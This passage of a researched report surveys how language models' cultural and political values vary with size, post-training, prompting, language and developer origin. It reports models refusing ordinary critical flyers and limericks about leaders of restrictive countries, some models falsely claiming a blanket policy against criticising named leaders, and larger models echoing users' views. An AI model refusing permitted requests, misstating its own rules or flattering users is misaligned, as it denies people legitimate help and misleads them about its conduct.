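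The study also tested whether the models matched Americans better than they matched local people. Five of the six models did so in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In Dutch, the bias towards the United States shrank as Gemma models got larger, but there was no consistent trend across languages and model families. The study included no poor country, so it can't show whether larger models understand Bangladeshis or Ethiopians better than smaller ones do.

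### Size, age and training

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. Many are newer and were trained on more recent text. Developers may also give their largest models more post-training, because those are the ones they sell. In Exler and colleagues' comparison, the two 32-billion-parameter models were both reasoning models, so the middle size also differed in the kind of training. Models of different sizes may not be comparable even within a single family. Google trained the 2B and 9B Gemma models, but not the 27B model, to imitate a more capable one.

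Release dates do not fully explain why larger models lean further left. Exler and colleagues found that Llama 3 models leaned about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of equivalent size, much less than the 13 points between their smallest and largest groups of models. Elbouanani and colleagues compared models from the same family and generation, though they had to assume that the small and large versions had learned from similar data. Fulay and colleagues, who controlled the later training themselves, found that larger reward models usually leaned further left than smaller ones.

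These studies agree on the direction, so it is reasonable to expect a larger model to lean further left than a smaller one from the same family. They don't establish how much further in general, because each uses its own scale and few families have been tested. The evidence doesn't support any trend on the cultural map. The evidence for convergence is broad but hard to interpret, because models trained on much of the same web text are not independent tests of whether capability leads to particular values.

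Nearly all of the evidence concerns models with at most a few hundred billion parameters, released by early 2025. The 2026 studies by Trhlik and colleagues and by Zhou and Ackerman used newer models but were not designed to compare sizes, and companies rarely disclose the size of their leading models. A cleaner test would be to train base models of several sizes on the same text, give them identical post-training, and survey them before and after that step. The PaLM study came closest because it included models with and without instruction tuning. In both groups, the tendency to repeat the user's view grew with size.

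## What post-training adds to the skew

Surveying the same model before and after post-training would show which stage the skew comes from. Several research groups have done something close to this, either by comparing base models with the assistants that developers built from them or by training models themselves and saving copies along the way. The answer matters to anyone who wants to change the skew, because a company can choose the examples, raters and rules it uses in post-training but can't rewrite the web text that the base model learned from.

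### How post-training can move values

In supervised fine-tuning, a model picks up the views and manner of whoever wrote the example answers, even if the developer only meant to teach it to follow instructions. Another language model often writes these answers. The examples can also be almost all in one language. The fine-tuning data for Zephyr, an open chat model, were 99.9% English, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024).

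The next stage, preference optimization, trains the model on raters' choices between pairs of answers. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the preferences of English speakers mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that most later datasets of human preferences come without a description of the raters. GPT-4 did the rating for three of the four chat models they studied.

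The choice of raters affects how well a model handles a culture. In *CARE* (2025), training on preferences about other cultures alone lowered a model's scores for handling Chinese and Arab culture. Adding preferences from the culture itself raised them, from 2.98 to 3.50 out of 10 for Arab culture and from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese. These scores measure awareness of a culture's customs, so a model could score well without sharing the culture's values.

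A developer can also write principles and have a model judge answers against them, as Anthropic does with the document it calls Claude's constitution. The people who write the principles then have the influence that raters have in other methods. A principle about respecting a user's free choice, for instance, would favour answers that tell an Indian woman to decide for herself about an arranged marriage. None of the comparisons below separates the effect of written principles from that of the rest of post-training.

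### How a small preference becomes a large one

Optimization can also enlarge a preference that raters barely hold. In the usual procedure, the developer trains a reward model on the raters' choices, then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward *r*, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the optimal policy, meaning the answer probabilities that do best on this objective:

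$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer, and π_base is the starting model's probability of giving that answer. A larger inverse temperature, *β*, weakens the penalty and lets the model move further. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* to the power *βr*, and the denominator rescales the results to add to 1.

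Suppose a question has two answers, one favouring a woman's own choice of husband and the other her parents' choice. The starting model gives each answer half the time, and the reward for the first is higher by 0.1. Optimization multiplies the odds of the first answer, initially 1 to 1, by *e* to the power 0.1*β*. At a *β* of 10 the odds become 2.7 to 1, so the model gives the first answer 73% of the time. At a *β* of 50 they become 148 to 1, or about 99%. The table also includes a case where the higher-reward answer starts as the minority view.

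| Starting share of the favoured answer | *β* = 1 | *β* = 10 | *β* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 97% |

A reward gap of 0.1 is small. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a rater chooses the first answer with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−Δ), where Δ is the gap. With a gap of 0.1, about 525 of 1,000 raters would choose the first answer and 475 the second. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a *β* of 1 reproduces that split, while a *β* of 50 makes it give the first answer about 99% of the time.

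The figures describe the optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. Developers also rescale rewards, so the same *β* can have different effects on two models. The formula also implies that if both answers earn the same reward, the starting split does not change however hard the developer optimizes, which matters for the experiments below.

### Political lean before and after

Base models and assistants appear to differ sharply on political tests. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) tested 24 chat models, which mostly came out left of centre, and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to +10, the chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social one. The base models scored close to the centre, almost where random answers would have put them.

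Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive, so they may not show that post-training creates the lean. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained none of the permitted answers, compared with 11% for the chat models. Software sorted the replies, and when Rozado sorted a sample himself, he agreed with it on only 56% of the base models' replies, compared with 93% of the chat models'.

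A base model's incoherent replies can hide its political lean. Suppose a base model picks the left-wing answer 70% of the time when it follows the question, but it follows only a fifth of the questions and picks at random between two answers on the rest. It will choose the left-wing answer 54% of the time. If post-training only teaches the model to follow every question, that figure rises to 70%, although its underlying lean has not changed. Rozado acknowledges that the preferences could come from the pretraining text and appear only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

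Later work gives this explanation some support. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found base models near the centre on political tests, but its three other methods showed a very mild left lean in them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined OLMo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI releases copies from each stage of training. On eight policy issues, all the copies leaned the same way and differed only in strength. They generally favoured welfare spending and environmental protection, and opposed restrictions on migration. The base version leaned only weakly, and on two of the issues its position was not statistically significant.

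Rozado also showed that a small amount of further training can change the direction of the skew. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages by left-leaning writers and publications, together with left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 itself had written, and another copy on about 32,000 right-leaning passages. Each set came to roughly seven million tokens (words or pieces of words), far less than the text used in pretraining. Each copy moved to the intended side on all the tests.

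### Agreement with different countries

Ryan and colleagues made the comparison for national opinion, using 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered. They used a version of the Jensen–Shannon measure to score how similar two base models, and the chat models built on them, were to each country. They then subtracted each country's score from the United States' score. The table gives the results for Llama 2 in percentage points, where a positive number means that the model was closer to Americans than to people in that country.

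| Compared with | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| China | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | +3.5 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. All the base models were closer to Nigerians than to Americans, and all the chat models were closer to Americans. The gaps between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly, so the models moved towards a group of countries more than towards the United States in particular.

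The shifts are only a few points, and all of these models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. The base models' closeness to Nigeria may also have little to do with Nigerian opinion, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over the options will be closest to whichever country is most divided.

Meta never released the version of Llama 2 that had only supervised fine-tuning, so the table cannot show which stage caused the change. A separate experiment suggests that preference optimization does not always pass on a reward model's views. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which has the best flag. They had the reward model used to train the chat model Starling score each of 181 countries as the answer. It rated the United States above 99.4% of the others. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking correlated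 with the respondents' at 0.93.

Starling's own ranking of countries correlated poorly with the reward model's and resembled those of other models built on the same base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up during preference training, so the reward model had little chance to influence the answers. When all 181 countries were included, the reward model ranked Morocco first, so its preferences were not purely American either.

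### Norms, preferences and the pull of Japan

Post-training does not shift every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests whether models follow a local custom or allow a personal preference that conflicts with it. For example, a guest in India can wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food is hot.

Instruction tuning, another name for this kind of post-training, moved Llama 3.1 8B furthest towards allowing the preference and moved Qwen3 4B slightly in the same direction. It moved DeepSeek 7B and especially Mistral 7B towards following the custom. If post-training always taught Western individualism, all four should have moved in the same direction as Llama. Borah and colleagues think that some training data may reward respect and propriety while other data reward the user's freedom to choose. However, the comparison includes only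 one small model from each family, and if a base model answers almost at random, any consistent tendency in its instruction-tuned version will look like a shift.

Allowing a preference is not always the Western answer either. In one scenario, a diner in the United States must choose between tipping 15–20%, which is the American custom, and rounding up the bill. Across the study, the post-trained models allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. A model that applied individualism everywhere would let the Indian guest start eating as readily as it lets the American diner leave a small tip. The pattern looks more like a stereotype about which cultures are strict.

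Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, compared the stages of training more closely. They wrote 1,320 questions about culture that named no place, such as what traditional dances exist, and told the model to choose one. They first tested eight leading models in 24 languages. The models mostly named a country where people speak the language of the question. When they named another country, it was most often Japan or the United States, and Japan was the most common for five of the eight models.

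The researchers then compared base and post-trained versions in English, rewording the prompt so that a base model could complete it. In six of eight pairs, the post-trained model named more countries than its base model but gave a larger share of its answers to the United States and Japan. They measured this concentration with entropy, rescaled so that 1 means a model names countries equally often. Entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs and barely changed in the other, Gemma 2 9B.

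OLMo's published stages show when the drop occurs.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the drop happened when the models were trained on example answers. Later stages recovered half of the loss in the 32B model and a quarter or less in the others. These results show when post-training narrows a model, but they are only indirect evidence about its values, because a model that readily names Japan does not necessarily answer moral questions as Japanese people do. They also give reason to doubt that the narrowing is simply Western.

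### Following values through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the training themselves, so they could separate the effect of the data from that of the method. They started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and fine-tuned each separately on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote to teach general tasks.

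The researchers took their test questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. After removing purely factual ones, they kept 550, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. One question was whether to close the gates and stop immigration. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

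They used these averages to calculate how far a model's stance moved during a stage of training and how early it came close to its highest or lowest point. On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and of a supportive answer by 15.

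The difference comes from the datasets. Among the WildChat conversations on the tested topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides, so fine-tuning on WildChat passed one company's policy on to models from two other companies.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two standard preference datasets and three methods. PPO uses a reward model and a penalty, as in the formula above. DPO skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs of answers, and SimPO also drops the comparison with the starting model. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, changed the probability of a supportive answer.

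| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The researchers describe these changes as minimal or absent, which fits most of the table but not the bottom row. SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change is larger than Alpaca's 15-point shift on immigration, though the topics differ.

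They attribute the general stability to the preference data. The chosen and rejected answers usually took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so the formula's reward gap between the positions was almost zero. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on these pairs with either the supportive or the opposing answer preferred.

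DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO raised support by 15 points, and PPO left it almost unchanged in both cases. PPO probably had little effect because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and the stance moved further when the researchers weakened that penalty. A heavy penalty corresponds to a small *β* in the formula, so even one-sided preferences may have little effect if the developer keeps the model close to where it began.

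All four models are small, and the study did not compare any of them with survey respondents. A model that becomes more supportive of immigration may be moving closer to public opinion in one country and further from it in another.

### Training towards one pole

Post-training may also affect whether a model can still express the views it was trained away from. Dierking and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Each of their everyday scenarios offered two reasonable actions representing opposite poles of one of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model towards each of the 12 poles, then tested the copies on scenarios kept out of training, including every scenario about work and family.

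Early in the first pass through the training data, the models' default positions shifted to the side they were being trained to take. They chose that side on nearly all new questions, even when they had originally leaned the other way. The shift extended to topics they had not been trained on and to answers in their own words. Preference methods had the same effect.

The researchers then told the models to answer from a stated point of view, such as one that puts individual autonomy first. At the start of training, the models could adopt either of two opposing views. As training went on, more and more of them gave the answer they had been trained to give, whichever view the prompt asked for.

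A model might fail because it refuses the instruction or because it cannot tell which answer fits the other view. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described a pole to the models and asked which of the two actions expressed it. Performance fell at much the same rate as steerability, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures. They then briefly trained copies of Llama that scored close to zero on both matching and steerability to match actions to poles. Both scores rose above 90%, while the default stayed mostly where earlier training had put it.

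The quick recovery suggests that the models had not lost their knowledge of the opposing view. They may have learned to pick one kind of option in multiple-choice questions regardless of the instruction. Some copies that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in free text, though this ability also declined with more training. The recovery is weaker evidence because the matching questions and the steering instructions had similar wording.

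Commercial assistants learn from many kinds of data at once, and the researchers do not claim that their one-sided training resembles this. But their experiments show that having a skewed default is a separate problem from being unable to move away from it, and that a developer can fix the second problem without changing the default. The paper also proposes a training method that preserves a range of perspectives.

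The experiments also bear on the claim that capable models reach better values by reasoning. All three models adopted whichever pole the researchers chose, even if they had started at the other. However, the researchers deliberately picked questions with two reasonable answers. Testing for resistance would be more informative on a question such as whether wife-beating is justifiable, where one answer is plainly worse.

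### Creating, sharpening or redirecting the skew

Sharpening is the best-supported account of the political lean. OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage, and base models of other families showed a faint left lean when researchers tested them without a quiz. The political associations that Fulay and colleagues suspected in their base models would also fit. Santurkar and colleagues' early comparison instead suggests a change of direction, from moderates to liberals, though noisy answers may explain part of that shift.

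Post-training appears to do more to make models resemble people in particular countries. Llama 2's base model was barely closer to Americans than to Jordanians, while its chat version was clearly closer to Americans. But the base model may already have had a weak tendency that became visible only once the model answered coherently, and the 7-billion-parameter models of 2023 are too few to tell which explanation is right. On customs and personal preferences, the direction of the change depended on the model.

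Developers could train a model to lean in almost any direction, so the similar lean of so many companies' assistants needs a common explanation. Rozado suggests that some developers trained their models on ChatGPT's answers, but he doubts that all of them did, or that they did so heavily enough to explain the whole pattern. The other possible cause is overlap in the models' pretraining text. Researchers could compare the two explanations by post-training copies of one base model in the same way, changing only who wrote the example answers. If a copy trained on Jordanian writers' answers still moved towards Americans' views, the pretraining text would be the more likely cause.

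## Knowing another culture's values and holding them

Dierking and colleagues' retraining test suggests that a model can hold information about a value without favouring it. The same is true of another culture's values, and claims that a model "understands" Jordan or Indonesia often treat three different abilities as one.

A model can *describe* a culture's values, for instance by estimating how many Jordanians think abortion is never justifiable. It can *answer as a member*, replying as a Jordanian probably would when prompted to. Or it can have those values as its *default*, so that they shape its advice when nobody has mentioned Jordan. A model may do the first two without the third, just as an anthropologist may describe a village's marriage customs accurately and fill in a questionnaire as a villager would, but raise her own children by other rules.

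ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could explain the Indonesian word *malu* but did not apply that meaning in their advice. Dictionaries translate it as "shame" or "embarrassment", but anthropologists have described something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people, such as a person has when speaking out of turn in front of elders. In The Jakarta Post, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound recounts asking the three models about it. When asked what the word means, they mentioned its social side, but when a scenario simply used the word, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

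### Estimating what people in 48 countries think

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, tested on a large scale how well models describe the values of different cultures. Some academics have proposed replacing survey participants with models, which makes sense only if the models can predict the participants' answers. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements from 1 to 5 on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity (sanctity and degradation).

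As Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers adjusted the human answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate each statement. Ten repetitions of every question gave 103,680 estimates. For each country *c*, they measured the overall error as the distance between the estimated averages and the real ones:

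$$d_c=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(\hat{m}_{ck}-m_{ck}\right)^2}$$

Here *m* is the real average for concern *k* and *m̂* is the model's estimate. A model that was half a point too low on all six concerns would have a distance of 1.22. A model that was exactly right on five and 1.22 points off on purity would have the same distance, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their size.

The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concern of people in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care, and in most countries they underestimated equality and purity.

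If the models projected their own values onto everyone, they would make their largest errors about the people least like them, and the regional pattern fits that. But they also overestimated how much Westerners care about authority, which is hard to explain as projection because the models usually take left-leaning positions themselves. The researchers attribute the errors to stereotyping. People tend to overrate the virtues of groups like their own and underrate those of outsiders, and text written mostly by Westerners may carry the same distortion.

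Rating habits could account for part of the error. Survey researchers have long found that respondents in some countries agree more readily with almost any statement. If Nigerians rated everything half a point higher for that reason, a model that missed the habit would seem to underestimate how much they care about all six concerns. Subtracting each country's average over the six concerns would remove this effect and show whether the models get the relative weight of purity and equality right.

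Two other tests support the broad finding. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the concerns of non-Western populations. The pattern also appeared when the researchers tested a different theory of morality on data from 63 countries. They recruited the main sample online, so it is probably more educated and better connected than each country's population as a whole. If such people are closer to Western opinion than their compatriots, the models' real errors may be larger than measured.

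Models can still predict moral views in other countries, though less accurately outside the West. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with survey answers on moral topics from dozens of countries. The best models' correlation with the World Values Survey was about 0.90. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones, which means the models captured about two-thirds of the variation in people's answers in the West and a little over a third elsewhere.

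### "You are a citizen of Jordan"

The simplest way to get a model to answer as a member of a culture is to tell it in the prompt which country it comes from. Tao and colleagues called this *cultural prompting*. It brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to survey answers from 71% to 81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it made no difference or made the match worse.

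Cultural prompting produces this gain without changing the model's default answers. When the prompt doesn't mention a country, the model gives one set of answers, and one point on a map can't be close to both Jordan and Sweden. Even a model at the exact centre would have a sizeable average distance from all the countries. Cultural prompting lets the model answer separately for each country, so its average distance should fall if it knows anything useful about them. For countries that were already close to the default, as Finland was to GPT-4o, prompting could improve the match only a little and could make it worse.

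Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with public parameters, using the sentence "You are a citizen of X". They then used a program to optimize the wording. It had a language model propose instructions, tested each one on a set of countries, and kept whichever brought the answers closest to the survey data. The researchers scored the chosen instruction on countries not used to select it. The table gives the average distance from the countries on the map. For the automated results, GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, proposed the instructions.

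| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of X" | Automated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The plain sentence cut the distance by 29% to 56%. The automated instruction did better than the plain sentence for four models and worse for Llama 3.3. When a much smaller model proposed the instructions, most of the advantage disappeared, and Gemma 3 did worse than with the plain sentence.

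The improvement varied widely between countries. The automated instruction brought GPT-OSS 120B 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 units closer to the United States. A shift as large as Jordan's, from a change of instruction alone, means that the model already contained a good deal of information about how Jordanians answer these questions but did not use it by default. Some countries remained outliers after optimization, and some instructions that improved the average fit worsened it for particular countries.

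A low distance on the map is also a modest achievement. The researchers scored the optimizer on the same measure it was optimizing, which rests on ten questions whose national results are public. A model that had memorized the published results for Jordan could reproduce them without being any better at advising a Jordanian. Eren and colleagues similarly warn that a shorter distance need not mean appropriate behaviour in conversation or document analysis.

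Cultural prompting can also fail on a Western country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models Hofstede's questionnaire, with and without a prompt naming one of six countries. They converted the answers to scores on Hofstede's six dimensions and added up the gaps between a model's scores and a country's. Across the six countries, prompting brought seven of the eight models closer, but Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away.

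Prompting for France made the models match France less well overall, and all eight ended up closer to the United States. In Hofstede's data, the French accept hierarchy and avoid uncertainty much more than Americans do, so the two countries should be easy to tell apart. The models seem to have answered as generic Westerners, with American scores. Prompting for Iran barely changed the total difference, while prompting for India reduced it by 22%.

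### Whether language or developer changes the default

Users rarely state their nationality, so a model's behavior without a cultural prompt matters more to most of them than its behavior with one. The language of the question and the country where the developer works might change that default.

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questions to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in English and in Simplified Chinese. In each language, they told each model that it was American, that it was Chinese, or nothing about its nationality. The table shows the six models' total distance from China.

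| Language and prompt | Total distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,350 |
| Chinese, no country | 1,145 |
| Chinese, told to be Chinese | 1,059 |
| English, told to be Chinese | 948 |

Switching to Chinese brought the models 15% closer to China's values, and naming China in an English prompt brought them 30% closer. The closest match to China was GPT-4.1, an American model, when it was questioned in Chinese with no country named. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of language and persona, including Chinese questions with a Chinese persona.

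The exact distances are not very reliable, partly because they depend on which models a study includes. Hofstede's formulas add a constant to each score, and the researchers chose it to make the midpoint of the scores in their study 50. Suppose the models' raw scores for individualism ran from −20 to 60. The midpoint would be 20 and the constant 30. If another model with a raw score of 100 joined the study, the midpoint would rise to 40, the constant would fall to 10, and every other model would lose 20 points without changing an answer. The two studies included different models, countries and numbers of repetitions, and DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 68.5 in one and 97.1 in the other.

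Luther and Brown also reworded the questions to ask what "the average person" feels, so the test partly measures how well models describe people's values. The comparison of languages included only two countries, so being nearer to the United States than to China is weak evidence that a model resembles the United States. In the study with six countries, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were nearest to Iran by default. Llama 3.1 was also close to India and France, probably because its scores were in the middle of the range. The order of countries for DeepSeek is better supported, because both studies found its models far from China.

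Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared one multilingual model's moral judgments in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The judgments varied with the language, but the variation did not reproduce the differences between countries, and they matched the surveys best for WEIRD countries. Rystrøm and colleagues' results for Danish and Dutch were similarly uneven.

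Chatbots' answers in Indonesian suggest that a model can be fluent in a language and still keep assumptions from another culture. In a Jakarta Post article, the writer describes a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. He got a fluent reply advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. When the writer asked three chatbots about *pendidikan*, or education, in both languages, the answers centred on personal autonomy, critical thinking and preparation for work, and left out most of the ethical discipline that Indonesian educational traditions have stressed.

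This is one scholar's reading of the replies, without counts or Indonesian raters, so it shows that the pattern occurs but not how often. Many Indonesian parents also want schooling to lead to a job, so the replies might look less foreign if they were compared with parents' survey answers instead of a tradition. The finding about *malu* is stronger because the models' advice failed to meet the standard set by their own definitions.

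Models made for non-Western users have not clearly escaped the pattern. AceGPT, from Saudi and Chinese institutions, was post-trained on Arabic text, so it should be a good test of whether local data shift the default. It refused to answer the question on national pride, which kept it off the cultural map, so Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale as an illustration. This put AceGPT among countries in East Asia and eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They do not endorse that position, and AceGPT's answers on abortion were also the noisiest in the study. They also asked every question in English, which may be the wrong language for testing what a model learned from Arabic text.

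AceGPT's refusal leaves its default unknown, so it can't be counted as either Western or Arab. The Chinese Qwen models, which did answer, fell in the self-expression half of the map. The model a developer builds on may matter more than where the developer is based. According to the Jakarta Post article, SEA-LION, for Southeast Asia, and Kan-LLaMA, for the Indian language Kannada, add local vocabulary and cultural information to American models.

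The same article reports an exception. When someone describes a disagreement at work, DeepSeek and Qwen tend to advise silence or indirect phrasing to preserve harmony, while Western models recommend correcting the colleague directly in private. This is compatible with DeepSeek's American-looking questionnaire scores because Hofstede's questions do not cover how to correct a colleague. A survey profile can therefore miss differences in the advice people receive, as Jung and colleagues found for sexism and racism.

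### Government control of particular subjects

A model's origin most clearly affects its answers on subjects that governments police. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of these values includes freedom, equality and justice alongside patriotism and harmony, so the requirement does not dictate an answer about divorce or arranged marriage. The Measures also prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, which leaves a Chinese company very little choice about how its model describes the status of Taiwan.

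Such control can reach models that no Chinese regulator supervises. Scholars at American universities reported in *Nature* in May 2026 that US-built models are vulnerable to it when they learn from non-English text that governments have influenced. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but answered in Chinese that this depends on how one defines "democracy". The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but a state that controls what its newspapers print would not need to try, because it also controls much of the text from which a model learns the country's language.

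The Chinese answer may resemble Chinese public opinion as well as the official position, since respondents in China tell the World Values Survey that their country is fairly democratic. Researchers can't easily separate public opinion from the official position where the state controls the media. But the government has a position to defend on this subject, and a shift in answers about it isn't evidence of a shift in answers about how children should treat their parents.

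Models can also treat countries differently when the language of the request stays the same. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of ten models from six companies by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. The Board sent every request in English from an Australian address. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticizing authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick in 34% of cases for the restrictive group and 14% for the permissive one.

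Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the King of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting royalty. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticizing named leaders but wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or Charles III. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Training text, later training, deliberate restrictions and concern for the user could all contribute. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so a model might reasonably infer that the user would hand out the flyers there and risk arrest. Concern for the user explains the limerick results less well, because that request mentioned no protest. The sample is also small, with five countries in each group, and the groups differ in more than their speech laws.

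Japan, Taiwan and Chile are on the permissive side, so the groups do not divide the West from the rest. The models also refused without approving of the restrictive governments. The Board asked them whether the user should support each leader or government, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest. The models cited human rights when they advised against supporting restrictive governments, and often cited the danger and legal risk when they said there were no good reasons to protest. The Board warns that a model's explanation is an unreliable guide to what caused its behaviour, but the explanation is still part of the values the model expresses. A model with the outlook of a devout Thai royalist would also refuse to write the flyer, but its reason would be that the king deserves reverence.

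## Neutral models and plural models

A developer that doesn't want its model to favour one population's values has four main options. The model can decline to take sides, present several views, adapt to the user, or vary its answers in proportion to a population's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues named the last three in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. A *steerably pluralistic* model can adopt a given perspective, and a *distributionally pluralistic* one gives each answer about as often as a given population does.

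### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose a woman whose father has told her to leave her job asks a model whether adult children must obey their parents.

A model that declines to say whether a daughter should obey her father might reply that this is a personal decision. That reply takes a side, because it gives the decision to her, while people who believe in obedience think it belongs to her father. Saying only that it can't advise her would avoid taking a side but wouldn't help her. The developer must also decide which questions the model should decline. Few people would want it to stay silent on whether adult children may beat their parents, so staying silent about obedience depends on judging that reasonable people disagree about it.

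A model that presents several views could explain that some people see obeying one's parents as a lifelong duty, while others think adults owe their parents respect and care but not obedience. Someone has to choose which views to include. Some families would include a father's right to choose his daughter's husband, while others would be outraged to see it presented as an option. A survey can show how common each view is, but not which ones are reasonable.

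If the woman says she is devout and wants to honour her father, an adaptive model would use that as the starting point for its advice. This approach assumes that her outlook should guide the advice and that the model has identified it correctly. A model that infers her outlook from her language or country may give her neighbours' opinions, which she may not share. If her father asks the same model, it could tell him that he deserves obedience and tell her that she is free to refuse.

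If a model expresses views in proportion to their popularity, someone must choose which population to measure. Suppose 10% of the 10 million people in one country believe in obedience, and 80% of the 90 million in another. Weighting every person equally would make the model favour obedience 73% of the time, while weighting every country equally would make it do so 45% of the time. Either way, the advice a woman receives would depend partly on chance. The method also treats a view's popularity as a reason to express it, even if the view is that a man may sometimes beat his wife.

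### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for bias

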